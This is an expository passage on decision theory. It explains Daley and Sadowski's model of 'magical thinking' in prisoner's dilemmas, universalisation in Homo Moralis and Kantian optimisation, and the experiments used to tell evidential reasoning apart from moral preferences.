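But Nozick says that the value of expressing something can vary with the context, including how recently the person last expressed it. If the symbolic value of one-boxing rose in proportion to 2q − 1, it would work like the earlier bonus that changed with the predictor's accuracy, and an observer could not use switching points to distinguish it from weight given to EDT. Nozick's full formula for decision value includes a third weight, for symbolic utility, which an observer using the formula would also have to estimate.

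## Estimating non-causal reasoning from prisoner's dilemma choices

Few experimenters have the reliable predictor that Newcomb's problem requires, but they can use a prisoner's dilemma, which needs only a second player. If a player thinks her opponent will probably choose as she does, the opponent's move plays the role of the prediction. *Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) shows how to measure this kind of reasoning from the games in which a player cooperates. Magical thinking here means acting as if one's own choice made the opponent more likely to choose the same. An EDT agent can behave this way without believing that her choice influences her opponent's.

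### The games and the players

The data are the choices of a group of players in many different prisoner's dilemmas. Each player faces an anonymous opponent and plays each game once, so nobody can reward or punish anyone later. For every game, the observer records whether each player prefers to cooperate, prefers to defect or is indifferent. A player's own payoffs are as follows.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
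|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | r | p − y |
| Player defects | r + x | p |

Here r is greater than p, and x and y are positive. A player gains x by defecting against a cooperator and y by defecting against a defector.

Each player has a degree of magical thinking, α, between 0 and 1. She gives probability α to her opponent matching whatever she does, and 1 − α to her opponent choosing independently. If an independent opponent defects with probability P, her two options are worth

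V(cooperate) = αr + (1 − α)[P(p − y) + (1 − P)r],

V(defect) = αp + (1 − α)[Pp + (1 − P)(r + x)].

A player with α = 0 always defects, while a player with α = 1 always cooperates because she compares only r with p. α is the probability she gives to her opponent cooperating if she cooperates, minus the probability she gives to it if she defects. The corresponding difference for an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem is 2q − 1.

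Now rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

V(cooperate) − V(defect) = α − (1 − α)[(1 − P)x + Py],

so she is indifferent when

(1 − P)x + Py = α/(1 − α).

The left-hand side is what she expects to gain by defecting on an opponent who chooses independently. In the game between Adam and Eve, x and y are both 1, so a player is indifferent if α is 0.5. When P is also 0.5, such a player thinks her opponent will match her with probability 0.75, which was Adam's threshold.

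### Who cooperates

Daley and Sadowski do not let players believe just anything about P. The players all believe that everyone's α comes from the same distribution, and F(α) is the share of people they believe to be below α. Cooperation becomes more attractive as α rises, so every game has a cutoff, α*, with defectors below it and cooperators above. In equilibrium, P equals F(α*), and a player exactly at the cutoff is indifferent:

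[1 − F(α*)]x + F(α*)y = α*/(1 − α*).

Suppose players believe that α is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that F(α) = α. If x is 4 and y is 1, the cutoff α* is 2/3. Two thirds of independent opponents then defect, so the expected gain from defecting is (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2, which equals α*/(1 − α*). If x is 1 and y is 4, the cutoff rises to about 0.77, because most opponents defect in both games and y therefore gets more weight than x in the expected gain.

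Some distributions allow several cutoffs in the same game. When y is larger than x, a player gives up less by cooperating if more of the others cooperate, so a large group of players with similar values of α might all cooperate or all defect. Daley and Sadowski prove that every game has exactly one cutoff if F does not rise too steeply, meaning that F′(α)/F(α) is at most 1/(α − α²) for every α between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution meets this condition.

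### Five axioms about choices

The axioms mention only the players' choices, not α or F.

- Invariance: multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every payoff, does not change anyone's choice.
- Continuity: as x and y change gradually, no player jumps from strictly preferring one action to strictly preferring the other.
- Monotonicity: if a player defects or is indifferent in one game, she strictly prefers to defect when x or y is higher and neither is lower.
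- Convexity: a player who strictly prefers to defect in two games also does so in any game whose x and y lie on the straight line between them, and the same holds for cooperation.
- Interplayer sensitivity: if one player starts to defect at lower gains than another, then she is more sensitive to x, relative to y, when she is about to switch.

The last axiom is new. Its rationale is that a player who switches at low gains does so in games where many people still cooperate, so she is more likely to meet a cooperator and collect x.

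Daley and Sadowski prove that the choices satisfy all five axioms if and only if their model explains them with an F that meets the steepness condition. The choices also uniquely determine each player's α and the value of F at that α. The first axiom lets the observer rescale the payoffs. Continuity, monotonicity and convexity together imply that a downward-sloping straight line separates the games in which a player cooperates from those in which she defects, unless she always makes the same choice. The interplayer axiom ensures that a single F can fit every player.

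### Calculating α and F from the line

A player is indifferent in every game on her line, so she is at the cutoff in all of them. F(α*) is therefore the same number throughout, her own F(α), written F below. Solving the indifference equation for y gives

y = α/[(1 − α)F] − [(1 − F)/F]x.

Let s be the size of the slope and I the intercept, the value of y where the line reaches x = 0. Then s = (1 − F)/F, so

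F = 1/(1 + s).

The intercept is I = α/[(1 − α)F], which means that α/(1 − α) = IF = I/(1 + s). Hence

α = I/(1 + I + s).

If the intercept is 2 and the slope has size 1, α and F are both 0.5. This player is indifferent when x and y are both 1, and when x is 0.5 and y is 1.5. The table compares her with two other possible players.

| | Intercept | Size of slope | α | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
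| Ben | 4 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Cleo | 4 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.4 |

Ana and Ben can share one view of the population, but Ana and Cleo cannot, because Ana believes that half of all players are below 0.5 and Cleo believes that only 40% are below 0.62. Ana and Cleo each fit the model, but together they violate the interplayer axiom.

When x and y are equal, an observer can infer α without knowing what a player expects her opponent to do. The expected gain from defecting is then x whatever P is, so a player who switches at x has α = x/(1 + x). In an experiment by Charness and colleagues that Daley and Sadowski cite, 60% of subjects cooperated when x and y were both 1/4, so according to the model 60% had an α above 0.2. When x was 4 and y was 1, 23% cooperated. If the subjects correctly expected 77% of opponents to defect, the expected gain from defecting was 1.69, so 23% had an α above about 0.63.

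Other experiments also find that cooperation falls as x and y rise, which supports monotonicity. Daley and Sadowski say that the available data are too incomplete to test convexity directly, and that experimenters have not focused on the pattern described by the interplayer axiom. These gaps matter for the estimates of F, which depend on the slope of each player's line.

F also describes only what the players believe, and a finite group's choices reveal it only at the members' own values of α. Daley and Sadowski's *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"* (2016) considers an infinite group and adds axioms under which the belief is accurate. The main axiom is that if a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in several games, the true expected loss from cooperating, given how people actually play, is the same in all of them.

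### Could the cooperators just be kind?

The supplement also asks whether the same choices could come from players who care about others and make no connection between their own move and their opponent's. For altruism, suppose that a player adds k times her opponent's payoff to her own, where k is less than 1. By cooperating, she gives a cooperating opponent 1 + y more than he would otherwise get, and a defecting opponent 1 + x more. The difference in value between cooperating and defecting is therefore

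k[1 + Px + (1 − P)y] − [(1 − P)x + Py].

If the most altruistic type of player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, everyone less altruistic defects, so P is 1 and k(1 + x) = y. Suppose k is 0.5 and x and y are both 1. If x then rises to 3, she cooperates, because if she defected, everyone else would too, and cooperating would then be worth 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 more to her than defecting. The higher reward for exploiting cooperators makes her cooperate because it also increases how much her cooperation benefits a defector. This violates monotonicity, which a magical thinker would never do.

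Moderate altruists are harder to detect. If a player with k = 0.25 is exactly in the middle of the population, half of the others defect when she is indifferent, and her indifference line is x + y = 2/3. An observer who applied Daley and Sadowski's formulas to this line would get F = 0.5 and α = 0.25, and would mistake her altruism for magical thinking. When x = y, an altruist cooperates if k(1 + x) > x and a magical thinker cooperates if α(1 + x) > x, so an observer who looks only at such games can't tell whether the measured parameter is k or α. The supplement proves only that some groups of altruists will violate the axioms, not that every group will.

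A player who dislikes unequal payoffs, or who wants to return kindness, will cooperate only if she thinks that enough others will. Everyone defecting is then an equilibrium in every game. In the supplement's version of reciprocity, with k now measuring how much the player cares about kindness, the value of cooperating over defecting is

k(1/2 − P) − (1 − P)x − Py,

so no one is indifferent unless P is below 1/2. A player who cares more about kindness than most people do can never be indifferent, because if she were, more than half of her opponents would be defecting. If she cooperates in some games, she must at some point jump straight to defecting as the gains rise. Inequity aversion leads to the same kind of jump. These players violate continuity, but Daley and Sadowski concede that continuity is hard to test, since experimenters can try only finitely many games.

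The observer could instead suppose that players follow CDT and get a bonus from the act of cooperating. To match a magical thinker's choices, the bonus has to be (r − p)α/(1 − α). It rises with the benefit of mutual cooperation but doesn't depend on x or y, the temptations that the player has resisted. Daley and Sadowski find this odd for a warm feeling about doing the right thing. (It would be less odd for someone who asks what would happen if everybody acted as she does, which leads to a similar formula.)

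They also apply their model to other symmetric games. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to go out together but prefer different events. Magical thinking has no effect in this game, because both going to their own favourite event is no better or worse than both giving way. The bonus would therefore have to be zero, and in games with almost the same payoffs it would have to favour one's own event in one case and the other person's in another. Experiments on the battle of the sexes roughly match the standard prediction. In hawk–dove games, where each player does best by playing hawk against a dove but two hawks do badly, the model correctly predicts more doves than the standard theory does.

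Random mistakes could also produce some cooperation, but under the usual model of mistakes they wouldn't produce the 60% that Charness and colleagues observed. In that model, people choose the more profitable action more often. In any prisoner's dilemma that action is defection, so fewer than half should cooperate.

### Telling players what their opponent has done

An altruist facing equal values of x and y makes the same choice whether or not she knows her opponent's move. An EDT agent may not, since her choice stops being evidence about a move she has already seen. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, ran an experiment that bears on this difference. Their subjects played several kinds of game, including prisoner's dilemmas. In some rounds they learned the opponent's move before choosing, and in others they chose without knowing it. Daley and Sadowski report these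 results:

| What the subject knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | Almost none |
| The opponent had cooperated | About 15% |
| Nothing about the opponent's move | 37% |

If these rates describe the same population, roughly a fifth or more of the subjects cooperated when they didn't know the opponent's move but would have defected on learning it, whatever it was. This is how Adam behaved when he followed EDT. The results are also evidence against reciprocity as an explanation, since it should make people most willing to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated. An FDT agent might also cooperate after seeing an opponent cooperate, if it thought the opponent had predicted its reply, but it's unlikely that an anonymous opponent could predict this.

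Shafir and Tversky interpret the results differently. They think that people facing uncertainty often fail to work through each possibility, and they explain answers to Newcomb's problem and to Wason's selection task, a puzzle about how to test a rule, in the same way. A subject who has not noticed that defecting pays more whatever the other player does might cooperate without treating her choice as evidence of anything. They also proposed the term "quasi-magical thinking" for people who act as if they believed that their action influences the outcome "even though they do not really hold that belief" (quoted in Hammond 2008, *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*). Hammond identifies this with evidential decision theory (EDT), but an EDT agent also needs to believe that its act and the outcome are correlated, which the description does not mention.

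Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the effect again using subjects' own beliefs about what others would do, rather than telling them what an opponent had done. It appeared in Shafir and Tversky's game, in an asymmetric version, and in a game with a single equilibrium that was not a dilemma. The last result seems to fit a general difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty better than a connection between the players' moves. Daley and Sadowski also mention that the result could reverse in an experiment by Clark and Sefton, where subjects played many one-shot games in a row with one player moving first, and suggest that so much repetition may have made subjects think more about reciprocity.

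*The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) reported similar behaviour in hypothetical choices about gambles and holidays. Ziano, Kong and colleagues repeated that study in *Replication* (2021). They found the effect when people could pay to learn an outcome before deciding (an effect size of 0.30, against 0.22 originally), but their results for a choice between gambles did not match the original. These findings make the general effect look less secure, but are only weak evidence about cooperation.

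Two other findings that Daley and Sadowski discuss help narrow down the explanation. Ellingsen and colleagues gave one player a passive opponent, so that she alone determined both payoffs, and found that more people chose the "defecting" option. An altruist would have the same reason to be generous in this version, but a magical thinker would have no opponent's choice to influence. Morris and colleagues varied which player moved first without revealing the first move, and found that subjects cooperated more when they moved first. The order should not matter to an EDT agent, because her choice is equally good evidence about her opponent's unseen move whether that move comes before or after her own. Some subjects apparently thought they could influence a choice their opponent had not yet made. These subjects could be following CDT with a false belief about what their acts cause.

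### Acting for the sake of a good sign

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested more directly whether people choose acts because of what the acts indicate. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercising. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, and others were told that such people tolerate it worse. After exercise, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a sign of long life, although keeping an arm in cold water for more or less time would not have made anyone live longer.

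In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which voters decide the margin of victory in an election. Only one theory let students imagine that by voting they could induce like-minded people to vote. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, even though a single vote had the same causal effect under both.

The two experiments test different decision theories. The cold-water test resembles the smoking lesion problem, where only EDT recommends the act that is a good sign. The voting experiment is more like a prisoner's dilemma between similar people, so an FDT agent might also vote if it thought many others followed the same decision procedure. But the students only said what they would do, and some may have thought their vote really would influence others, as the magical thinkers in Daley and Sadowski's model do.

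It is also unclear whether the students in the cold water were making the kind of decision EDT describes. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggest that people sometimes deliberately change their behaviour but then regard it as something they merely observed about themselves. They hypothesise that this requires some vagueness about what one is doing, and tested the hypothesis in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. In the cold-water task, it is hard to say whether one is holding on longer or simply feeling less pain, whereas it is clear whether one is taking one box or two. If the hypothesis is right, someone who held on longer in the water might still take both boxes.

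### Assumed payoffs

Daley and Sadowski's method takes the payoffs as given and uses choices to estimate α and F, not to infer utilities. They usually treat the payoffs as money, but their mathematics works equally well if the payoffs are utilities that the observer already knows. The model can then explain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs include everything the players care about, a possibility that Binmore rejects.

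If the observer measures payoffs in money but the players' utility is not linear in money, the estimate of α will be wrong. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $200 and mutual defection $100, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets $300 and the cooperator gets nothing. After rescaling, x and y are both 1, so the observer assigns an α of 0.5 to a player who is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. But if her utility is the square root of her winnings, x is about 0.77 and y about 2.41. If she also thinks that an opponent choosing independently of her is equally likely to cooperate or defect, her α is about 0.61.

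The invariance axiom provides a check on whether utility is linear in money. Suppose this player had an α of 0.55 and the same beliefs about her opponent. She would defect in the original game but cooperate if the experimenter added $1,000 to every payoff, because her utility is closer to linear at higher sums. Daley and Sadowski cite evidence that such changes make little difference in laboratories, and that televised games for very large sums show a similar pattern. An observer who did find a difference could first measure the players' utilities with Ramsey's gambles and use those as the payoffs.

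### Is magical thinking a mistake?

In *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking* (2014), an earlier version of their paper, Daley and Sadowski call evidential reasoning "observationally equivalent" to magical thinking. The published version limits this claim to the games in their domain. Both versions treat magical thinking as a cognitive error, because a player's choice does not directly influence her opponent's. But an EDT agent can agree that her choice has no such influence. Her choices in these games would match those of a CDT agent who wrongly believed in an influence of strength α, so an observer could not tell from the choices whether they came from a false belief or a different decision rule.

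A player might also give weight w to EDT and 1 − w to CDT. If x and y are equal and her own choice changes the probability of her opponent cooperating by a, she behaves exactly like a magical thinker with α = wa. As in Newcomb's problem, the observer would need something like conditional bets to separate the weight w from the belief a.

For an EDT agent, whether a positive α is a mistake depends on whether her choice is evidence about her opponent's. In Daley and Sadowski's model, players believe that everyone's α is an independent draw from a distribution they already know. From this belief alone, a player would learn nothing about her opponent from her own choice, so under EDT she should defect unless she has another reason to expect their choices to match.

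One possible reason is that she doesn't know how common cooperation is. Suppose she initially thinks every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and treats her own choice as a first observation. By Laplace's rule of succession, her probability that the next person cooperates is 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she defects. Her α is therefore 1/3, and when x and y are equal, she cooperates as long as they are below 0.5. This might help explain why, in several studies that Daley and Sadowski cite, people who defect are more likely to predict that their opponents will defect.

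But this kind of evidence weakens quickly. After seeing n other people play, her α is 1/(n + 3), or about 0.04 after 20 rounds with different opponents. Daley and Sadowski list an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette in which subjects played 75 rounds against changing opponents, with x at 0.33 and y at 0.11. Cooperation settled at about 37% after roughly 20 rounds. In that game a player needs an α of at least 0.1 to cooperate, whatever she expects others to do. If those who kept cooperating were reasoning evidentially, they must have thought that their opponents resembled them in some way that the earlier rounds had not shown.

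## Telling a decision rule from a moral preference

A player can also cooperate without treating her choice as evidence of anything. She may ask what would happen if everybody acted as she does, as Binmore's mother did, and prefer actions that would turn out well if everybody took them. Economists call this universalisation. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull built a model of it called *Homo Moralis*. Let π(a, b) be the player's own payoff when she plays a and her opponent plays b, and let μ(b) be the probability she gives to b. She values a at

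(1 − κ) Σ μ(b) · π(a, b) + κ · π(a, a).

The sum is her expected payoff, and π(a, a) is what she would get if her opponent also chose a. Her degree of morality, κ, ranges from 0, where she is an ordinary selfish player, to 1, where she is a full universaliser and ignores what her opponent will actually do.

Daley and Sadowski's magical thinker, who gives probability α to her opponent matching her, values a at

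(1 − α) Σ P(b) · π(a, b) + α · π(a, a),

where P(b) is the probability that an opponent choosing independently plays b. If P and μ are the same, the only difference between the formulas is the name of the parameter. Suppose Adam thinks Eve is equally likely to play Dove or Hawk. With κ = 0.5, he values Dove at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 and Hawk at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. With α = 0.5 and the same view of an independent Eve, he gets the same two numbers. An observer who applied Daley and Sadowski's calculation to a group of *Homo Moralis* players could find that all five axioms held, and would report each player's κ as her α.

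The parameter can be read as part of the player's beliefs (or of a decision rule such as EDT, which uses those beliefs) or as part of her preferences. An evolutionary argument for *Homo Moralis* does little to decide between these readings. *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (Salonia, 2025) reports that Alger and Weibull showed *Homo Moralis* preferences to be the only continuous preferences that are evolutionarily stable in every game their model covers. The result assumes that players don't know each other's preferences and tend to meet others like themselves. In such a population, a player's own act is evidence about her opponent's, so an EDT agent that cared only about its own payoff could also have a reason to cooperate.

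### Data that could separate the readings

An observer could ask Adam how likely Eve is to play Dove if he plays Dove, and how likely if he plays Hawk. With α = 0.5, he should answer 75% and 25%. With κ = 0.5 and no magical thinking, he should answer 50% both times. Ramsey's conditional bets would give him a reason to answer carefully. If the two answers are equal and he still cooperates, α can't explain his cooperation. Unequal answers are harder to interpret, because a CDT agent with a high κ may also believe that similar people choose alike but give this belief no weight when it decides.

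Telling a player her opponent's move provides a further test. With the payoffs rescaled as before, so that x and y are the gains from defecting against a cooperator and against a defector, a *Homo Moralis* player cooperates if κ/(1 − κ) is greater than her expected gain. When she doesn't know the opponent's move, this gain is an average of x and y, so it is at least the smaller of the two. If she cooperates without knowing the move, she must therefore also cooperate when told at least one of the two possible moves. An EDT agent that cooperates only because its choice is evidence about the opponent's move will defect once it learns that move, whichever it is. Some of Shafir and Tversky's subjects cooperated only when they didn't know the opponent's move, so α fits their choices better than κ does.

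Other sequential games provide evidence in the opposite direction, for a moral preference. In the trust game, the first player can give money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer, 2015) discusses an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and colleagues in which the first player gave everything in 11 of 34 games. In nine of those 11, the second player returned at least the original sum, and in three she split the total equally, as a full universaliser would. A second player who has already received the money gets no useful evidence from her own choice, so α doesn't explain why she returns any. A moral preference would explain it, but so would fairness or gratitude.

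Players who can randomise provide a third kind of data. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player €10 and mutual defection €8, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets €20 and the cooperator gets €5. If a full universaliser cooperates with probability p, she imagines her opponent using the same probability but drawing separately, which is worth

10p² + 25p(1 − p) + 8(1 − p)².

The universaliser's expected payoff is highest, at €10.89, when she cooperates with probability p = 9/14 (about 0.64). Roemer derives the general formula and notes that Kantian cooperation can therefore be less than complete. The universaliser would pay up to €0.89 for a randomising device instead of cooperating for certain. A magical thinker who is sure that her opponent will match her actual move values the same plan at 10p + 8(1 − p), so she cooperates for certain and would pay nothing for the device. The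 test can't tell the two apart if the magical thinker believes that her opponent copies her probabilities and then draws separately, because her calculation is then the same as the universaliser's.

### Salonia's example and theorem

Salonia's example of universalisation seems to contradict revealed preference altogether. Two players each go left, middle or right, and both receive the same amount in euros:

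| | Opponent goes left | Opponent goes middle | Opponent goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player goes left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player goes middle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player goes right | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A full universaliser goes left, the only action that pays anything if both players take it. If she thinks her opponent is equally likely to go left or middle, going left gives her an even chance of €1 and going middle gives her nothing. Her choice seems to show that she prefers the even chance to nothing. If she instead thinks her opponent is equally likely to go middle or right, going left gives her nothing, and either alternative gives her an even chance of €1. She still goes left, so she now seems to prefer nothing to the even chance.

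If the options are lotteries over money, she has violated the weak axiom, and no complete and transitive ranking of these lotteries fits both choices. Salonia points out that selfishness, altruism and inequity aversion never cause this reversal, since they are preferences over who gets what. The player doesn't have to be a full universaliser to make it. In the second situation, going left is worth κ to her, and going middle or right is worth (1 − κ)/2, so she goes left if κ is above 1/3. If she can also toss a coin between middle and right, which is worth 1/2, κ has to be above 1/2 for her to go left.

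A magical thinker with α in place of κ would make the same choices between the three actions without violating the axiom. With α = 1, she expects €1 for certain from going left in both situations. The observer sees a reversal only because he calculates her lotteries with the wrong probabilities. So the example shows that this pattern of choices can't come from a preference over money lotteries combined with a fixed belief. It doesn't show which of these two assumptions the observer should give up.

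Salonia's theorem starts from a ranking of actions instead of a preference over lotteries. The ranking includes mixed actions, which assign a probability to each thing the player can do. The theorem also takes as given a universalisation function, which maps each of the player's actions to the opponent's equivalent action. In *Homo Moralis*, the equivalent action is the same action.

The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and the player must not be indifferent between everything. If two actions lead to the same outcomes against every possible opponent, she must rank them by what would happen if each were universalised. The remaining two axioms concern independence, the requirement that if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Expected utility theory applies this requirement to all options, but Salonia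 applies it only to actions whose outcomes don't depend on the opponent, and to actions with the same universalised counterpart. He restricts it because the universaliser in the €20 game would otherwise violate it, since she prefers certain cooperation (€10) to certain defection (€8) but prefers a mixture of the two to either.

Salonia proves that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if the player maximises a weighted sum like the one in *Homo Moralis*, with the opponent's equivalent action in place of a. The ranking determines the player's beliefs uniquely and her utilities up to an affine transformation. The theorem doesn't establish that κ is unique, but an observer who knows the beliefs and utilities can usually calculate it from a single indifference, as with α. The utilities can be of any kind, so a player may both universalise and dislike inequality.

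The theorem requires a very rich set of actions including, for example, an action for each possible outcome that guarantees it whatever the opponent does. The theorem also has a gap for *Homo Moralis* itself. In that case each action is its own counterpart, so the axiom about different actions with the same counterpart never applies. A player could therefore combine her expected payoff and her universalised payoff by some nonlinear formula and still satisfy all the other axioms. An observer would need a further condition to justify a weighted sum with a fixed κ.

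### What counts as acting likewise

Salonia's example depends on the names of the actions. If we swap the names of one player's "middle" and "right", both players receive €1 whenever their actions have the same name. A full universaliser then has no reason to prefer left, and the reversal disappears, although nobody's options or payoffs have changed. To predict her choice, the observer must know which of her opponent's actions she regards as the same as her own.

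In the battle of the sexes, "acting likewise" might mean going to the same event or each going to one's own favourite. On the first reading, two full universalisers each go to their own favourite and miss each other. On the second, they randomise, because each sees that they would miss each other if both insisted on their favourite or both gave way. Roemer writes the game the second way because it makes the players' positions symmetrical.

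Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, proposed a different test for games in which people choose amounts, such as contributions to a shared project. A set of contributions is a Kantian equilibrium if no player would prefer to multiply everyone's contribution by the same factor. The test depends on where zero is set on the contribution scale, because moving zero changes the result of multiplying.

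Suppose two people put efforts e₁ and e₂ into a project, and each receives e₁ + e₂ minus half the square of her own effort. A selfish player chooses an effort of 1 whatever the other does. Two Kantians, who follow Roemer's test and imagine multiplying both efforts by the same factor, can settle on 2 and both do better. A Kantian who meets a selfish player chooses about 1.62. But if she counts only effort above the selfish level of 1, her opponent's effort is zero and stays zero when multiplied, so she imagines changing only her own effort and chooses 1. Two Kantians who count this way can still reach 2, but an observer who saw one of them only with a selfish player could not tell that she was a Kantian.

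Salonia's remedy is to treat actions as equivalent when each player gives up the same amount of utility relative to her own best outcome. Each player then imagines her opponent giving up as much as she does. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting on a cooperator is worth 3 and mutual cooperation is worth 2, a player who cooperates gives up 1, so she imagines her opponent giving up 1 by cooperating too. Grillo (2026) instead treats strategies as equivalent if they give all players an equal gain over the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which each player does best given what the others do. Neither definition depends on the names of the actions, but both compare one person's utility with another's, which the observer can't do from choices. Salonia accepts this objection but replies that every form of universalisation needs some comparison between people, if only of their actions.

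### Estimating κ

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) estimated κ alongside other motives. At Tilburg University, 136 subjects each made choices in 18 two-player games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six small trust games and six small ultimatum games. Each subject chose actions for both roles before learning which one she would have, and stated how likely she thought others were to take each action. The experimenters paid her for her choices in one randomly selected game and for the accuracy of her beliefs in another.

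One of the trust games shows how κ can be separated from a dislike of inequality. If the first player doesn't invest, both get 30 points. If she invests, the second player can give back, so that both get R, or keep the money, which leaves 10 points for the first player and 90 for herself. Consider a subject who expects others to keep the money. If she cares only about the outcomes she expects, R should make no difference to whether she invests. But suppose that she would give back as the second player herself, and that she doesn't mind being behind. With a positive κ, she invests if

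−20(1 − κ) + 2κ(R − 30) ≥ 0.

A subject needs a κ of at least 1/3 to invest if R is 50, but only 0.2 if R is 70. A subject with κ = 0.25 will therefore invest when R is 70 but not when it is 50, because of a payoff she never expects to receive.

The model had one parameter for κ, one for dislike of being behind and one for dislike of being ahead. Van Leeuwen and Alger set aside 24 subjects whose estimates were extreme. Among the other 112, κ had a median of 0.10 and a mean of 0.13, and ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. When they assumed that the subjects belonged to three types, they got these estimates:

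| Share of subjects | κ | Dislike of being behind | Dislike of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 17% | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 36% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

No type was purely selfish. The published version, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), also describes the subjects as two or three types, all with some Kantian concern. Adding κ to a model with only the two kinds of inequality aversion substantially improved the fit, on a score that penalises extra parameters. Adding reciprocity instead had a similar effect, and adding both improved the score about twice as much as either alone. The estimates of κ hardly changed when the model included reciprocity, so κ probably measures more than a tendency to return kindness.

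The estimates changed with the assumed utility of money. A single κ fitted to all subjects was 0.10 with linear utility and 0.20 with logarithmic utility, which fitted the data better. Since 83% of subjects made cautious choices in a separate lottery task, the higher figure may be more accurate.

A more basic doubt is whether the experiment measured κ or α. Van Leeuwen and Alger argue that magical thinking is a bias in beliefs and would therefore show up in the part of the formula that uses stated beliefs. This holds for a subject who overestimates how many people are like her. But subjects stated only one probability for each decision, and the formula keeps it fixed while a subject compares strategies. If she thinks others are more likely to give back when she decides to, a single probability can't represent this, and the effect will probably be included in the estimate of κ. Having subjects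 choose for both roles in advance doesn't help, because a subject's plan as second player may be evidence of how someone else would treat her as first player. Asking subjects for a separate belief for each of their own possible choices would have addressed the problem.

A simpler experiment rules out some other explanations. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017), in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation*, gave people a choice between "circle" and "square", with these payoffs:

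| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | €10 | €1 |
| Square | €15 | €6 |

For 20 participants, the temperature in Istanbul determined the column, and all 20 chose square. For 46 others, another person's choice between circle and square determined the column, and 13 of them (28%) chose circle. A participant who liked choosing circle for its own sake, or who couldn't see that square always paid more, should have chosen circle in both versions. Both κ and α predict the difference, because the temperature can't match a participant's choice the way another person's choice can.

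After rescaling, x and y are both 1.25 in this game, so a player with no other motive needs a κ (or α) of at least 0.56 to choose circle. If the Tilburg estimates are typical, few people have a value that high, so many of the 13 probably had other motives as well. Across several of Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's experiments, cooperators most often said they cooperated because joint earnings would be higher. The next most common reason was that they had made the choice they would like everybody to make. An observer who attributes all cooperation to a single parameter will overestimate it, whether it represents a moral preference or a decision rule.

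### Valuing the news itself

The same choice between a rule and a preference arises when an act is a sign of something about the person who performs it. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec's model of self-signalling puts the value of this news in the utility function. A person is unsure what kind of person she is, and her choices give her evidence about it. She values an act for its outcome and also for what it tells her about herself:

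V(a) = u(a) + λ Σ P(t | a) · v(t),

where t is a type she might be, v(t) is how much she would like to be that type, and λ is how much the news matters to her.

Suppose a woman would find it worth €12 to learn that she is generous. If she gives €5 to charity, she will be 80% sure that she is generous, and if she doesn't, she will be only 30% sure. The extra confidence is worth 0.5 × €12 = €6 to her, so she gives the money even if she doesn't care what the charity does with it. An observer who ignored the value of that confidence would conclude that the charity's work was worth at least €5 to her.

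Suppose a donor gives because she values the news that she is generous. The expected value of that news depends on the probability that she is generous conditional on her donating, which is also the probability EDT uses. An EDT agent that valued being generous as much as she values the news would make the same donation, even though it cares about being generous rather than about finding out that it is. Either explanation could also fit the students in Quattrone and Tversky's experiment, who may have kept their arms in cold water because they wanted a long life or because they wanted to believe they would have one.

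An experimenter could try to separate the explanations by telling students that an accurate test of life expectancy would follow immediately, whatever they did. A student who only wanted reassurance would then have little reason to endure the discomfort, since the reassurance would last only a few minutes. An EDT agent that wanted a long life would have the same reason as before to hold on, provided that its tolerance was still evidence of a long life when it chose.

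### Roemer and Salonia on optimisation

John Roemer would object to calling universalisation a preference. His cooperators have ordinary selfish preferences and differ from other people in how they optimise. A Nash optimiser takes everyone else's action as given and chooses the best reply. A Kantian optimiser asks which action she would most like everyone to take. In Roemer's example, two hunters can catch a deer only by working together. One hunter cooperates because the deer will feed him, and he need not care that it will also feed his partner. Roemer thinks that economists who explain cooperation by adding altruism or fairness to people's preferences have confused cooperating with caring about others.

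Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre describe the same idea with a "decision-relevant utility function", which assigns to each action the material payoff the person would receive if everyone took that action. She maximises this function, so she is rational in the usual sense, but her material interests haven't changed.

Roemer devoted a chapter of his book *How We Cooperate* (2019) to the question "Is Kantian Optimization Really Nash Optimization under Another Guise?" Salonia answers a version of it with a proof. Suppose the two players in a game have the same set of actions and both choose the same one. Their choices form an equilibrium between Kantian optimisers with selfish preferences exactly when they form a Nash equilibrium between *Homo Moralis* players with κ = 1. So an observer who sees people settle on such an equilibrium can't tell whether they are following a Kantian rule or have a Kantian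 preference.

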